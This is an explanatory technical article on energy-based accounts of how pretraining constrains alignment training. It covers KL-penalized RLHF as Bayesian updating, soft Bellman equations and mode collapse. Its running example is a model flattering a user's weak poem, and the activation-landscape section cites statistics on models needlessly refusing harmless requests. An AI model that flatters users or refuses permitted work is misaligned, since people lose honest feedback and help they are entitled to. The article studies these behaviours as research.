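# Energy-based views of how pretraining limits what alignment training can change in language models

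## Background: pretraining, alignment training and the idea of an energy

A large language model is a program that assigns probabilities to text. Developers build one in two stages. During pretraining, they fit it to an enormous body of books, web pages and code. During post-training, which covers all later training, they adjust it to answer questions, refuse some requests and behave politely and honestly. Alignment training is the part of post-training that aims at good conduct. The energy-based view uses terms from statistical physics to describe how the two stages relate. It assigns a number called an energy to every text the model could produce, with lower energies for likelier texts, and treats much of alignment training as adding a further number to each text's energy from pretraining.

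The energy-based view bears on whether alignment training that makes a model polite or honest changes the model's tendencies or only which of them show. Suppose a user shares a weak poem and asks for an opinion. Before alignment training, the most likely reply is flattery, and afterwards it is frank but kind criticism. This difference is easy to measure, but it is harder to find out whether the training removed the tendency to flatter or only outweighed it, in which case an unusual prompt or a little more training could bring the flattery back.

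### From text prediction to an assistant

During pretraining, a language model repeatedly receives the start of a document and assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. The training procedure then adjusts the model's weights, the numbers inside the network, to raise the probability of the token that did come next. After "The capital of France is", a model might give "Paris" a probability of 0.9. The loss, which training reduces, is the negative natural logarithm of that probability, here about 0.11. If the probability were 0.1, the loss would be about 2.3. Multiplying the probabilities of successive tokens gives the probability of a whole text.

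Predicting text well requires more than grammar. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, an essay from the AI company Anthropic, point out that continuing a worked solution of 347 × 28 requires some grasp of long multiplication. Similarly, continuing a story about two colleagues who want the same job requires some model of what each believes and wants. The training documents also include flatterers and bullies, so the model learns patterns for them during pretraining.

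After pretraining, the model is called a base model. It continues text but does not consistently answer questions. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on post-training, gives Meta's Llama 3.1 405B Base the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The model produces "George W. Bush" and then continues with text about the governor of Florida, an executive order and the calendar. Tülu 3 405B, a post-trained version of the same model, has the same fact, but it stops after naming Bush and giving the dates of his two terms. Even without further training, a base model can serve as a crude assistant if the prompt shows how an assistant responds. Marks and colleagues describe a 2021 experiment that placed fourteen sample conversations with a helpful assistant before the user's request.

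Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) usually comes next. Developers collect example responses and train the model to reproduce them, with the same loss as in pretraining. If a user types "What is the capital of France?", a base model may well continue with "What is the capital of Germany?", as if the text were a list of quiz questions. After SFT, it replies that the capital is Paris.

Writing good examples is slow, and people often find it easier to judge a response than to compose one. Developers therefore show people pairs of responses, ask which is better, and train a second network, the reward model, to predict the choice. It gives each response a score *r*. In the standard version, the Bradley–Terry model, the probability that a person prefers response 1 to response 2 is

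P(1 over 2) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r₁ − r₂))).

Scores of 2 and 1 give a probability of 73 per cent, and so do scores of 12 and 11, because the probability depends only on the difference between the scores.

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the model writes responses to a set of prompts, the reward model scores them, and training adjusts the weights to make high-scoring responses more likely. OpenAI made the full sequence of SFT, reward model and reinforcement learning well known with InstructGPT, a fine-tuned version of GPT-3. Jan Leike, then head of alignment research at OpenAI, gave an example in Axios' *An AI to follow instructions* (2022). When asked to explain the Moon landing to a six-year-old, GPT-3 might start discussing theories of gravity, relativity and the Big Bang, as a random web page could. InstructGPT replied that people went to the Moon, took pictures and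 sent them back for everyone to see.

A reward model is only a rough stand-in for human judgment, and a language model that chases its scores too hard ends up with repeated phrases, sudden changes of language or confident nonsense. Developers guard against this by penalizing departure from a reference model, often the SFT model. The quantity they maximize is the average reward minus β times the KL divergence from the reference model, where β sets the strength of the penalty. The KL (Kullback–Leibler) divergence measures how far one probability distribution *P* is from another, *Q*:

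KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) ln(P(x)/Q(x)).

Suppose the reference model answers a greeting formally half the time and casually half the time, while the new model answers formally 90% of the time. The KL divergence of the new model from the reference is 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.5), or about 0.37 nats (the unit used with natural logarithms). The divergence of the reference from the new model is 0.51 nats, so KL divergence, unlike an ordinary distance, depends on the direction in which it is measured. In the direction that RLHF uses, the penalty is largest for a model that often does what the reference model almost never does.

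### Energy and probability

An energy function assigns a number *E(x)* to each possible outcome *x*. The Boltzmann distribution converts these numbers into probabilities:

p(x) = exp(−E(x)) / Z, with Z = Σ exp(−E(x)).

The sum *Z* over all outcomes is called the partition function, and it serves only to make the probabilities add up to one. For example, three possible replies to the user with the weak poem could have energies of 0, 1 and 2.

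| Reply | Energy | exp(−energy) | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flattery | 0 | 1.000 | 66.5% |
| Frank criticism | 1 | 0.368 | 24.5% |
| Insult | 2 | 0.135 | 9.0% |
| Total | | Z = 1.503 | 100% |

Each extra unit of energy divides the probability by *e*, about 2.72. Adding 5 to all three energies would shrink every entry in the third column, and therefore *Z*, by the same factor, so the probabilities would not change. *The Little Book of Generative AI Foundations* (2026) makes this point about energy models in general. Only differences between energies affect the probabilities. The same was true of reward scores, because the Bradley–Terry formula is a Boltzmann distribution over two outcomes, with energy equal to minus the score.

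Physicists also divide the energies by a temperature before taking the exponential. Dividing by a temperature of 0.5 doubles the energy gaps in the table and raises the probability of flattery to 87 per cent. As the temperature falls towards zero, the probability of the lowest-energy reply approaches 100 per cent. At a very high temperature, the three replies are almost equally likely.

*Z* is quick to compute for three outcomes, but not for text. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10¹⁰⁰ replies of just twenty tokens, and if a model specified only energies, computing the probability of any one reply would require summing over all of them. The relative odds of two replies do not require this sum, because *Z* cancels, and many machine learning methods rely on this cancellation.

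The formula comes from statistical mechanics, where it gives the probability of finding a system in a given state at thermal equilibrium. It entered the study of neural networks largely in the 1980s. A Hopfield network has symmetrically connected units that are either on or off. Each pattern of units has an energy, and the network retrieves a stored pattern by moving to states of lower energy. Boltzmann machines add randomness to this process. According to *Energy-Based Dynamical Models for Neurocomputation, Learning, and Optimization* (2026), they can learn a distribution from data and generate new samples from it, and they become Hopfield networks at zero temperature.

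*A Tutorial on Energy-Based Learning* (LeCun, Chopra and colleagues, 2006) made the idea a general approach to machine learning. Training shapes a model's energy function so that observed configurations get low energy. Prediction means fixing the known variables and looking for the lowest-energy values of the rest. The approach doesn't require probabilities, which was part of its appeal. According to the slides LeCun and colleagues prepared for the tutorial, probabilities are a problem because "there are too many bad answers" whose probability would have to be lowered.

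In *An Energy-Based Perspective on Machine Learning*, Dai and Du (2026) describe most of machine learning in terms of energies, including next-token language models. In their account, methods differ in the energy they use, how they sample from it or minimize it, and how they fit it to data. They also stress that energies can be added. If one energy is low for fluent replies and another is low for kind ones, their sum is low only for replies that are both, and the corresponding probabilities multiply. KL-penalized fine-tuning combines energies in this way, with one coming from the pretrained model and the other from the reward.

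The energy of a text is only its probability on another scale. This definition doesn't determine whether a model will drift back to its earlier behavior when someone trains it further, and only experiments can show this. The physical picture can mislead here because low energy suggests stability in mechanics, as when a ball at the bottom of a valley rolls back after a nudge.

### The two rival answers

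One answer to the opening question is that post-training only reweights what pretraining supplied. The base model already replied to the poem with frank criticism 24.5 per cent of the time, and alignment training shifted probability to it from flattery and insult. On this view, the right prompt will still elicit the other two. The rival answer is that post-training can install or remove lasting preferences, meaning tendencies that appear across many kinds of prompt and persist when later training pushes against them. A rise in frank criticism from 24.5 to 90 per cent on this one prompt is compatible with both answers.

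Several researchers have argued that alignment training mostly brings out what a model learned in pretraining. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022), which announced InstructGPT, suggested that the training procedure "unlocks" capabilities GPT-3 already had. The procedure used less than 2 per cent of the compute and data of pretraining, which OpenAI took to be too little to teach the model much that was new. Zhou and colleagues went further in 2023 with the superficial alignment hypothesis, which holds that knowledge and capabilities come almost entirely from pretraining, and that alignment teaches a model which "subdistribution of formats" to use with people. Marks and colleagues make a related argument about character. They think pretraining equips a model to simulate many personas, and post-training "elicits and refines" one of them, the Assistant. They cite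 evidence that a model's internal representations of concepts mostly carry over from the base model to the post-trained one. They are unsure how complete this account is, and "refines" could cover a good deal of change.

Critics have made two objections to the superficial alignment hypothesis. The first is that it is vague. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) notes that terms such as "knowledge" and "capabilities" had no precise definition, so opponents could read them in ways that made the hypothesis easy to refute. The second is that post-training has grown. Lambert accepts that much of post-training draws out what the base model contains, and cites OLMoE, a small open model whose average benchmark score rose from 35 to 48 almost entirely through better post-training. But DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 used 147,000 GPU-hours for reinforcement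 learning, about 5 per cent of the 2.8 million used for pretraining, and the share has kept rising since. Lambert expects the elicitation view to hold only for light post-training. This growth in post-training weakens OpenAI's argument from compute, though a large training budget does not by itself show that the training added anything new.

Li and Liu (2026), in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, try to make the dispute testable by asking whether a behavior was within the base model's accessible support, meaning what it can produce with a finite budget of sampling, search and training. If so, post-training elicited the behavior; otherwise, post-training created it. The type of training does not determine which happened. SFT on solutions from a stronger model can introduce behavior the base model would never have produced, while reinforcement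 learning under a strong KL penalty may only amplify behavior the base model already had.

This is a test for capabilities, and it is not enough for preferences. A base model that can both flatter and criticize has both behaviors in its accessible support, so a shift from one to the other counts as elicitation in Li and Liu's terms, whether the shift is shallow or lasting.

*Value Drifts* (2025) tracked the stances that models express on contested topics such as abortion through successive stages of post-training. In a 3-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, the mix of stances present after SFT barely changed with further training on either of two popular open-source preference datasets, using any of three preference-optimization algorithms. This result could support the view that alignment training is shallow, because the later stage changed so little, or the view that it can instill values,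 because the stances left by SFT survived further training. The stability alone doesn't establish whether SFT gave the model those stances or selected them from the many that the base model could already express.

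## In what sense a language model has an energy function

A language model gives every complete response a probability, and the negative logarithm of that probability is an energy. For a prompt *x* and a response *y* made up of tokens y₁, y₂ and so on,

E(y | x) = −ln p(y | x) = −Σ ln p(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁).

Each term in the sum is the loss that pretraining would compute for one token, so the energy of a response is its total loss. The three replies to the weak poem have energies of 0.41, 1.41 and 2.41, which are the earlier values plus a constant that makes the partition function equal to 1.

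A language model has an energy function in this sense however it got its probabilities, whether it is a network with random weights or a post-trained assistant. The assistant's energy always equals the base model's energy plus some correction. Dai and Du call this form a residual energy model and note that it is exactly as flexible as an ordinary one. The existence of this sum is therefore no evidence that alignment training was shallow. The correction is informative only if something else, such as a known reward, determines it.

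A low-energy response is not necessarily typical. Suppose that at each of 100 positions a model gives one token a probability of 0.9 and another 0.1. The lowest-energy response uses the more likely token every time, but it appears only about once in 38,000 samples, and a typical sample contains around ten of the less likely tokens. A behavior such as flattery covers many responses, and its probability is the sum of theirs. A thousand flattering replies with an energy of 10 each have a joint energy of 10 − ln 1000, or about 3.1. Physicists call this joint quantity a free energy. Free energy also links whole responses to single tokens, because a partial response represents the set of all its possible completions.

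### From whole responses to single tokens

Blondel, Sander and colleagues (2025), in *Autoregressive Language Models are Secretly Energy-Based Models*, proved that an energy over whole responses and a set of next-token scores are two forms of the same thing, and gave formulas for converting each into the other. They work with rewards, where the reward of a response is minus its energy. They split it into immediate rewards *r(s, y)*, one for each token *y* that follows a context *s* (the prompt plus the tokens so far). If the reward depends on the response as a whole, all of it can go to the last token. The language model, for its part, computes a score *q(s, y)*, or logit, for each possible next token and converts the scores at that position into probabilities with the Boltzmann formula. The two descriptions give every response the same probability when

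q(s, y) = r(s, y) + V(s + y), with V(s) = ln Σ exp(q(s, j)).

Here *s + y* is the context with the new token added, and the sum runs over every token *j* that could come next. *V* is a log-sum-exp, a soft maximum that is always slightly above the largest score. Nothing follows the token that ends a response, so its score is its reward.

Two-token responses over the alphabet A and B illustrate the formula. The four possible responses receive rewards of 0, 0, 2 and −2 at the second token.

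| Response | Reward | exp(reward) | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| AA | 0 | 1.000 | 10.5% |
| AB | 0 | 1.000 | 10.5% |
| BA | 2 | 7.389 | 77.6% |
| BB | −2 | 0.135 | 1.4% |
| Total | | Z = 9.524 | 100% |

The calculation starts with the second token and works backwards. After A, both second tokens score 0, so the first-token score of A is ln(1 + 1), or 0.69. After B, the second tokens score 2 and −2, so the first-token score of B is ln(7.389 + 0.135), or 2.02. The Boltzmann formula turns 0.69 and 2.02 into probabilities of 21 and 79 per cent. After B, the second token is A 98.2 per cent of the time, so the probability of BA is 0.79 × 0.982, or the 77.6 per cent in the table.

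Both branches have an average reward of zero, yet the model is much more likely to choose B. After choosing B, it can still choose the second token, so the bad ending BB does little harm. If a coin toss decided the second token, the two branches would be equally good. A branch's score also depends on its number of endings, which is why A scores 0.69 although both of its endings have zero reward. Each doubling of the number of equally rewarded endings adds another 0.69.

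In reinforcement learning, this formula is called the soft Bellman equation. An ordinary Bellman equation sets the value of an action equal to its immediate reward plus the best value available afterwards. The soft version replaces the best value with the log-sum-exp of all the available values, and it describes an agent that maximizes reward plus entropy, a measure of how varied its choices are. Solving it generally takes repeated approximation, because an agent can return to earlier states and its actions can have random effects. For text, one backward pass gives the exact and only solution, because each token lengthens the context, so no context recurs within a response, and responses have a maximum length. Blondel and colleagues derive the equation without assuming an agent. They take the probabilities of whole responses, sum out the last token, divide to get its conditional probability,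 and repeat back to the first token.

The reverse conversion is a subtraction, r(s, y) = q(s, y) − V(s + y). It recovers the total reward of each response, and therefore its energy, up to a constant, but the division of either among tokens is partly arbitrary. Adding 5 to all the scores at one position doesn't change the probabilities, as with energies, but it moves 5 units of reward from the preceding token to the one at that position.

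### What the equivalence covers

The proof works in function space, meaning that it treats the scores as a table with a separate entry for each pair of context and next token, where any entry can take any value. A transformer computes all of these entries from one limited set of weights, so changing one entry usually changes others.

The two conversions also require very different amounts of computation. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, finding the energy of a given twenty-token response takes about two million scores, 100,000 at each position. Converting a general energy into next-token scores requires sums over about 10¹⁰⁰ responses. Pretraining avoids these sums. Blondel and colleagues show that, in function space, the lowest achievable loss is the same whether one fits an energy to whole responses or next-token scores to the same data. A model that reached the minimum of the ordinary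 pretraining loss would therefore have the right *V* built into its scores without anyone having calculated it.

Blondel and colleagues take this as a partial answer to Bachmann and Nagarajan, who argued in 2024 that next-token training is short-sighted and produces models that fail to plan. In the example, the score of B already reflects a reward that arrives one token later, and the same holds over any distance. Blondel and colleagues therefore argue that planning failures must come from the difficulty of reaching the minimum of the training loss, not from the training objective. This is a fair defense of the objective, but it doesn't establish that any actual model plans well, because actual models don't reach the minimum. It also doesn't show how a network arrives at a forward-looking score, since a memorized table of good openings would satisfy the equation as well as deliberate planning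 would.

Next-token scores are also likely to be harder to learn than the energy they represent. An energy function scores a finished response, whereas a next-token model must score each token using only the preceding text, and that score must also account for every possible continuation. Blondel and colleagues list this double burden among the limitations of their result, and Dai and Du describe it as a tradeoff for easy sampling. Even when the energy is simple, with each variable interacting directly with only a few others, summing over the possible continuations generally produces a complicated function of all the preceding text.

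For some energy functions, exact computation is impractical. In *Hidden Biases in Conditioning Autoregressive Models*, Pachet and Roy (2026) construct a model that first writes a random string of zeros and ones, which encodes a guess at the solution of a logic puzzle. If the guess is right, the response ends there. If not, the model adds one more random token, which halves the probability of each wrong response. Every step is easy to compute, but anyone who could reliably find the most probable response, which is the one with the lowest energy, could solve the puzzle whenever it has a solution. Finding that response is therefore NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as a large class of problems for which nobody knows a fast general method. Computing the total probability of all responses of a given length is harder still, since it amounts to counting the puzzle's solutions. Pachet and Roy connect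 this to the fact that a model asked for a line of exactly twelve syllables often misses by one. Checking a finished line is simple, but choosing its third word with exactly the right probability requires knowing how likely each option is to lead to a valid ending.

*Limitations of Autoregressive Models and Their Alternatives* (2021) shows that next-token models cannot represent some distributions, however much data and computation go into training, unless the number of parameters grows faster than any polynomial in the length of the text. Energy models can represent these distributions, but they give up efficient sampling. *Guaranteed Generation from Large Language Models* (2024) proves a version closer to alignment. If P ≠ NP, there is a fast next-token model and an easily checked rule such that no fast next-token model produces exactly the first model's responses that obey the rule. So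 "the same model, but only its acceptable answers" can be a well-defined energy function that no practical next-token model matches. These are worst-case results that rely on logic puzzles encoded in text, and they leave open whether rewards for honesty or kindness are nearly as hard.

### How close a finite model can come

When an exact match is out of reach, one can ask how much damage an approximation does. The question matters for alignment because KL-penalized training aims at a target that an energy defines, and it tries to fit a next-token model to that target. Blondel and colleagues call this distilling an energy model into a next-token model. If *q\** denotes the exact scores, *q* the model's scores and *T* the maximum length, they prove that

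KL ≤ 2T · max |q\* − q|,

where the maximum runs over every context that can follow the prompt and every next token. The bound holds in both directions of the KL divergence. At a single position, a score error of at most ε contributes at most ε directly and at most another ε through the normalizing sum. The errors then add up over *T* positions.

With a limit of 500 tokens and a largest error of 0.01, the bound is 10 nats. This is very loose compared with the 0.37 nats for the move from 50 to 90 per cent formal greetings in the earlier example. For small errors the true divergence is much lower, because it cannot exceed ε²/2 at each position, or 0.025 nats in total here. A more serious problem is that the largest error is taken over all contexts, including some so strange that neither training nor use would ever reach them. A model could therefore be accurate on everything people ask and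 still have a large maximum error.

Blondel and colleagues combine the bound with an earlier theorem on transformers to show that, for any ε, some transformer achieves a divergence of at most 2Tε. The theorem requires the width of the network's internal vectors to grow with the vocabulary. It also guarantees only that suitable weights exist, and training may not find them.

Their experiments use two settings small enough to check every possible response. One has a vocabulary of 8 tokens and responses of length 4, for 4,096 sequences, and the other has 4 tokens and length 8, for 65,536. The researchers chose a target distribution over the sequences and trained two transformers on it. The energy model gave each whole sequence a single score, while the next-token model saw only the preceding tokens at each step. Both reached the same minimum loss, and their loss curves stayed close throughout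 training, which the theory does not predict. This happened even with a network of 3,633 parameters, fewer than the number of sequences. After conversion with the formula, the energy model's scores closely matched those the next-token model had learned independently.

The scores no longer matched when the target put almost all its probability on a single sequence. The KL divergence still went to zero, but the scores stayed far apart, because widely different scores can produce a probability of nearly 1. Two models can therefore behave almost identically but score the alternatives they almost never produce quite differently. The experiments confirm the algebra but provide little evidence about large models. They also do not directly test distillation by reinforcement learning, because both networks learned from the same data rather than one learning from the other.

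### Three different landscapes

Researchers often picture an energy function as a landscape in which each point has a height. Work on language models uses this picture for at least three different things, and arguments about alignment can switch between them unnoticed.

| Landscape | What a point is | What its height is | What moves downhill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outputs | A complete response | Minus its log-probability | A search for the likeliest response |
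| Weights | One setting of all the weights | Average loss on some data | Training |
| Activations | The network's internal state at one token | A score from a chosen energy function | Steering during generation |

The four two-token responses are an example of the output landscape. In ordinary sampling, the model writes each response in one pass and produces high- and low-energy responses in proportion to their probabilities, rather than moving step by step toward lower energy. *Topological constraints on self-organisation in locally interacting systems* (2025) also describes this sampling as drawing from a Boltzmann distribution, and says that a model with a fixed context window cannot converge to a single stored pattern at any temperature above zero.

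In the same work, Blondel and colleagues also discuss the weight landscape. They note that the loss is convex in the scores, so it forms a single bowl with no separate valleys to get stuck in. But training adjusts the weights, and the loss is not convex in the weights. For example, a tiny network that multiplies its input by one weight and then by another gives the same output with weights of 2 and 0.5 as with weights of 0.5 and 2. Halfway between these settings, at 1.25 and 1.25, the output is 56 per cent larger. If the original output was right, the loss is higher at this midpoint than at either of the original settings.

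Jiang, Ou and colleagues (2025) built an activation landscape in *Mitigating Over-Refusal in Aligned Large Language Models via Inference-Time Activation Energy* by training small separate networks to score a language model's internal states. They trained the networks to give low energy to states from helpful answers to harmless requests and from refusals of harmful ones, and high energy to states from needless refusals and harmful answers. The method moves the model's internal state a short step towards lower energy at each token, without changing the model's weights. On a benchmark of harmless requests that models tend to refuse, this raised the share that Llama 3.1 8B Instruct answered from 57.3 to 82.6 per cent. Compliance with harmful requests went from 10.7 to 9.4 per cent. The researchers sorted answers from refusals by looking for phrases such as "I cannot", so the landscape partly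 reflects that rule. Different labels would have produced a different landscape over the same model, whereas a model's probabilities fix its output energies up to a constant.

A result about one of these landscapes does not automatically apply to another, because each can change while another stays the same. Steering changes the output energies without changing the weights. Conversely, the tiny network produces the same outputs with weights of 1 and 1 as with weights of 2 and 0.5. But a small training step at the same learning rate changes the output of the second version about twice as much. Two language models with identical probabilities for every response could likewise react differently to the same fine-tuning. So low energy for flattery among a model's outputs doesn't imply that the weights are in a basin that will draw the model back to flattery.

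The word "energy" also has other uses that are easy to confuse with these. *Resolving Action Bottleneck* (2026) defines a token-level energy as minus the log-sum-exp of the raw scores at one position, and treats low values as a sign of confidence. In the notation above this is −V(s), which shifts when a constant is added to all the scores, even though no probability changes. It can still be useful in a particular trained network. On a puzzle game, its average over the tokens that encode moves correlated at 0.54 with how much rewards varied between attempts. *Think Consistently, Reason Efficiently* (2025) begins with the energy of a next token and then moves to an energy over latent embeddings, which are internal vectors that replace written reasoning steps. The second energy comes from an additional model and does not follow from the first.

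Some researchers build the network itself around an energy. Dehmamy, Hoover and colleagues (2025) do this in *NRGPT*, where one block of shared weights processes the tokens repeatedly and each pass follows the gradient of an energy over their internal states. They prove that under certain conditions this energy eventually falls from pass to pass, though the versions that satisfy the conditions do not always perform best. An ordinary transformer has no such guarantee. Dai and Du point out that a single attention operation can match one step of energy minimization in a modern Hopfield network, but that a general network layer is not the gradient of any energy. A standard language model therefore has an energy over its responses even if its internal computation does not minimize one.

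## The pretrained model as a prior in the formula for post-training

In KL-penalized reinforcement learning, the reward determines the correction that training adds to the reference model's energy. For a given prompt, let p₀(y) be the reference model's probability of response *y*, let p(y) be the trained model's probability, and let r(y) be the reward. Training tries to maximize the average reward minus β times the KL divergence:

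J(p) = Σ p(y) r(y) − β Σ p(y) ln(p(y)/p₀(y)).

### Deriving the optimum

The first step is to write the reward as a logarithm, r(y) = β ln exp(r(y)/β). The two sums then combine into one:

J(p) = −β Σ p(y) ln[ p(y) / (p₀(y) exp(r(y)/β)) ].

The expression p₀(y) exp(r(y)/β) would be a probability distribution if it added up to one. Dividing it by its sum *Z* gives a distribution p\*:

p\*(y) = p₀(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z, with Z = Σ p₀(y) exp(r(y)/β).

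Substituting p\* into the previous line gives

J(p) = β ln Z − β KL(p‖p\*).

*Z* depends on the reference model and the reward but not on the trained model, so training can affect only the last term. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are equal, so p\* is the unique best model. This result requires only that *Z* be finite, which holds whenever rewards have an upper limit. In *Exponential families from a single KL identity*, Dymetman (2026) derives this result and several related ones from that property of KL divergence alone.

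Li and Liu derive the same formula with calculus. At the optimum, r(y) − β ln(p(y)/p₀(y)) has the same value for every response, because otherwise moving a little probability from a lower-valued response to a higher-valued one would raise J. A response with a high reward therefore gains probability until the growing penalty offsets its extra reward.

Taking minus the logarithm of p\* turns the product into a sum of energies:

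E\*(y) = E₀(y) − r(y)/β + constant.

For example, suppose the reward for a reply to the weak poem is 1 for frank criticism, 0 for flattery and −1 for an insult, with β = 0.5.

| Reply | Reference energy | Reward | New energy | Old probability | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flattery | 0 | 0 | 0 | 66.5% | 26.8% |
| Frank criticism | 1 | 1 | −1 | 24.5% | 72.7% |
| Insult | 2 | −1 | 4 | 9.0% | 0.5% |

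The unchanged reference model has J = 0.15. A model that always gave frank criticism would get the full reward of 1, but subtracting its KL penalty of 0.70 would leave J = 0.30. The optimum in the table has J = 0.46.

β behaves like a temperature for the reward only. Halving it to 0.25 doubles the reward's contribution and raises frank criticism to 95 per cent, while the energies from the reference model stay as they were. (Physicists usually write β for the inverse of a temperature, so the convention here is the reverse of theirs.) Li and Liu consider the objection that such physical language is only a metaphor. They reply that the objective really does have the mathematical form of a free energy, and that they do not assume training reaches thermal equilibrium.

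The formula is older than language models. Dymetman traces it to work on control theory by Kappen in 2005 and Todorov in 2007, and to Ziebart's work on reinforcement learning in 2010. He says researchers who fine-tune language models largely rediscovered it. Solving the formula for the reward gives the starting point of direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains on human comparisons without a separate reward model.

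### Reward as evidence

Bayes' rule has the same form. It multiplies the prior probability of a hypothesis by the probability of the evidence under that hypothesis, then rescales the results so they add up to one. In *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) match the reference model to the prior, exp(r/β) to the evidence, and p\* to the posterior.

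Dai and Du describe a filtering procedure that accepts each reply from the reference model with probability exp((r − r_max)/β), where r_max is the highest possible reward. With the rewards above, it accepts every frank criticism, 13.5 per cent of the flattery and 1.8 per cent of the insults. About a third of all replies pass, and 72.7 per cent of those are frank criticism, as in the table. The posterior is the reference model's distribution given that the reply was accepted. Fine-tuning tries to produce this distribution directly, without generating and discarding the other two-thirds or so of replies.

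Korbak and colleagues use this reading to explain why the KL penalty helps. Without the penalty, the optimal model produces the single highest-scoring response every time. Even a perfect reward and unlimited exploration wouldn't prevent this collapse, because the collapsed model is the one that maximizes expected reward. They also point to fine-tuning methods that fit a target distribution without reinforcement learning and do about as well. In their view, RLHF works because it fits a target distribution, and the reinforcement learning is incidental.

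The Bayesian reading separates two ways for alignment training to fail. Developers can specify the wrong target, for instance through a reward model that scores flattery highly, or the trained network can approximate a good target badly. Korbak and colleagues admit that this reading does not explain why average reward during RLHF grows roughly with the square root of the KL divergence, as other researchers had found. It also offers little help in choosing β.

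The word "evidence" is not fully literal here, because developers control how far the model moves from the prior by choosing β, whereas in ordinary Bayesian inference the data determine this. Halving β squares every factor exp(r/β), which has the same effect as counting each piece of evidence twice, even though nobody has collected new ratings.

The case for the prior is that real reward models are unreliable, and their scores mean little on unusual text. The mathematics alone does not show that the prior should have the influence it does. If a reward captured everything people wanted from responses, including any variety, there would be little reason to preserve the habits of web text, and a model that always gave the best answer would be fine.

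The prior can also change during training. Dai and Du distinguish a penalty for leaving a fixed reference model from a penalty for leaving the model's most recent version. In the second case, each round starts from the last round's result, so the rewards add up. If every round reaches its optimum with the same reward, ten rounds with β = 1 give the same result as one round with β = 0.1 against the original model. After enough rounds, the original probabilities hardly matter. A training program can therefore use a KL penalty without the pretrained model acting as a fixed prior.

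### When a rare response overtakes a common one

For any two responses *a* and *b*, dividing one new probability by the other removes *Z*. Taking logarithms gives

ln(p\*(a)/p\*(b)) = ln(p₀(a)/p₀(b)) + (r(a) − r(b))/β.

Post-training adds the reward advantage divided by β to the old log-odds between two responses. Suppose the reference model gives a rare response a probability of 0.001 and a common one 0.5. The common response is 500 times as likely, so it leads by ln 500, or about 6.2, in log-odds. With β = 0.1, the rare response overtakes the common one when its reward advantage passes 0.62.

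| Reward advantage of the rare response | Odds, rare to common | Rare response's share of the two |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 500 | 0.2% |
| 0.4 | 1 to 9 | 10% |
| 0.6 | 1 to 1.2 | 45% |
| 0.8 | 6 to 1 | 86% |
| 1.0 | 44 to 1 | 98% |

The log-odds rise linearly with the reward advantage, but the rare response's share of the pair's probability stays near zero for a long stretch and then climbs steeply. Lowering β has a similar effect. With a reward advantage of 0.5, the rare response gets 23 per cent of the probability at β = 0.1 and 98 per cent at β = 0.05. Li and Liu use this to explain why reward training can seem to change a model's behavior suddenly. At β = 0.1, a test that recorded only the more likely of the two responses would show no change up to an advantage of 0.62 and a complete switch just after it. But the formula describes finished models trained with different rewards or penalties,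 so it doesn't show how quickly the switch would happen within one training run.

An advantage of 0.62 is small, since under the Bradley–Terry model it means people prefer the rare response 65 per cent of the time. If developers use the scores without rescaling them, a two-to-one majority of raters favoring that response is enough to reverse odds of 500 to 1 against it.

The same amplification exaggerates the majority's preference when people disagree. Suppose raters prefer one of two responses 70 per cent of the time, and the reference model finds both equally likely. At β = 0.1, the optimal model gives the majority's choice 99.98 per cent of the time. Xiao, Li and colleagues call the extreme form of this "preference collapse" in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (2024), and show that it can happen even if the reward model represents human preferences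 perfectly.

Setting β to 1 removes the amplification but keeps the reference model's bias. If the reference model favors the minority's choice by 9 to 1, the optimum gives the majority's choice only 21 per cent of the time. Xiao and colleagues therefore replace the KL penalty with a bonus for varied responses, which removes the reference model from the target. On real text, they restrict the method to responses that resemble natural language, a restriction that the reference model otherwise provides. In Llama-2-7B, the divergence between the trained model's choices and the reward model's preferences was 1.57 nats, compared with 2.23 under standard RLHF. In OPT-1.3B, it was 0.68, compared with 1.16. Both models' choices still differed considerably from the raters' proportions.

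### What the reward leaves unchanged

When two responses have the same reward, the last term in the log-odds formula is zero, and the ratio of their probabilities is the same as in the reference model. Reinforcement learning on mathematics or code often produces such ties, because an automatic checker gives every correct answer the same score.

Suppose the reference model solves a problem by algebra 9.9 per cent of the time and by geometry 0.1 per cent of the time, and otherwise fails. If correct answers earn 1 and wrong ones 0, the optimal policy at β = 0.1 is correct 99.96 per cent of the time. But algebra still outnumbers geometry by 99 to 1, so almost every answer now uses algebra. A smaller β removes more of the wrong answers but doesn't change that ratio. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, conclude that under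 the usual settings the optimal policy gives a narrow range of responses, whatever algorithm is used for training.

Small differences in reward have the same narrowing effect when β is low. At β = 0.001, a difference of 0.01 between two good answers multiplies the odds in favor of the higher-reward one by about 22,000. GX-Chen and colleagues propose raising the reward of good but rare answers by just enough to offset their lower probability under the reference model. In the example, geometry would need an extra 0.46, which is β ln 99. In experiments on language models and on models that design molecules, this correction made outputs more varied without lowering their quality. The prior therefore strongly influences the ranking of good answers by default, but developers can easily remove this influence if they can recognize the rare answers they want and the model produces some of them during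 training.

Other researchers describe the KL penalty as a protection against collapse. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that if the reference model gives every action some probability, so does the optimum. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes the collapse to maximizing average reward and treats the KL penalty as a counterweight that needs careful tuning. These results are compatible with those of GX-Chen and colleagues, because "collapse" can mean either that a response's probability is exactly zero or that it is too small for the response ever to appear in practice. No finite reward can cause the first, but a small β can cause the second. At β = 0.001, a reward disadvantage of 1 multiplies the odds of a response by exp(−1000), or about 10⁻⁴³⁴.

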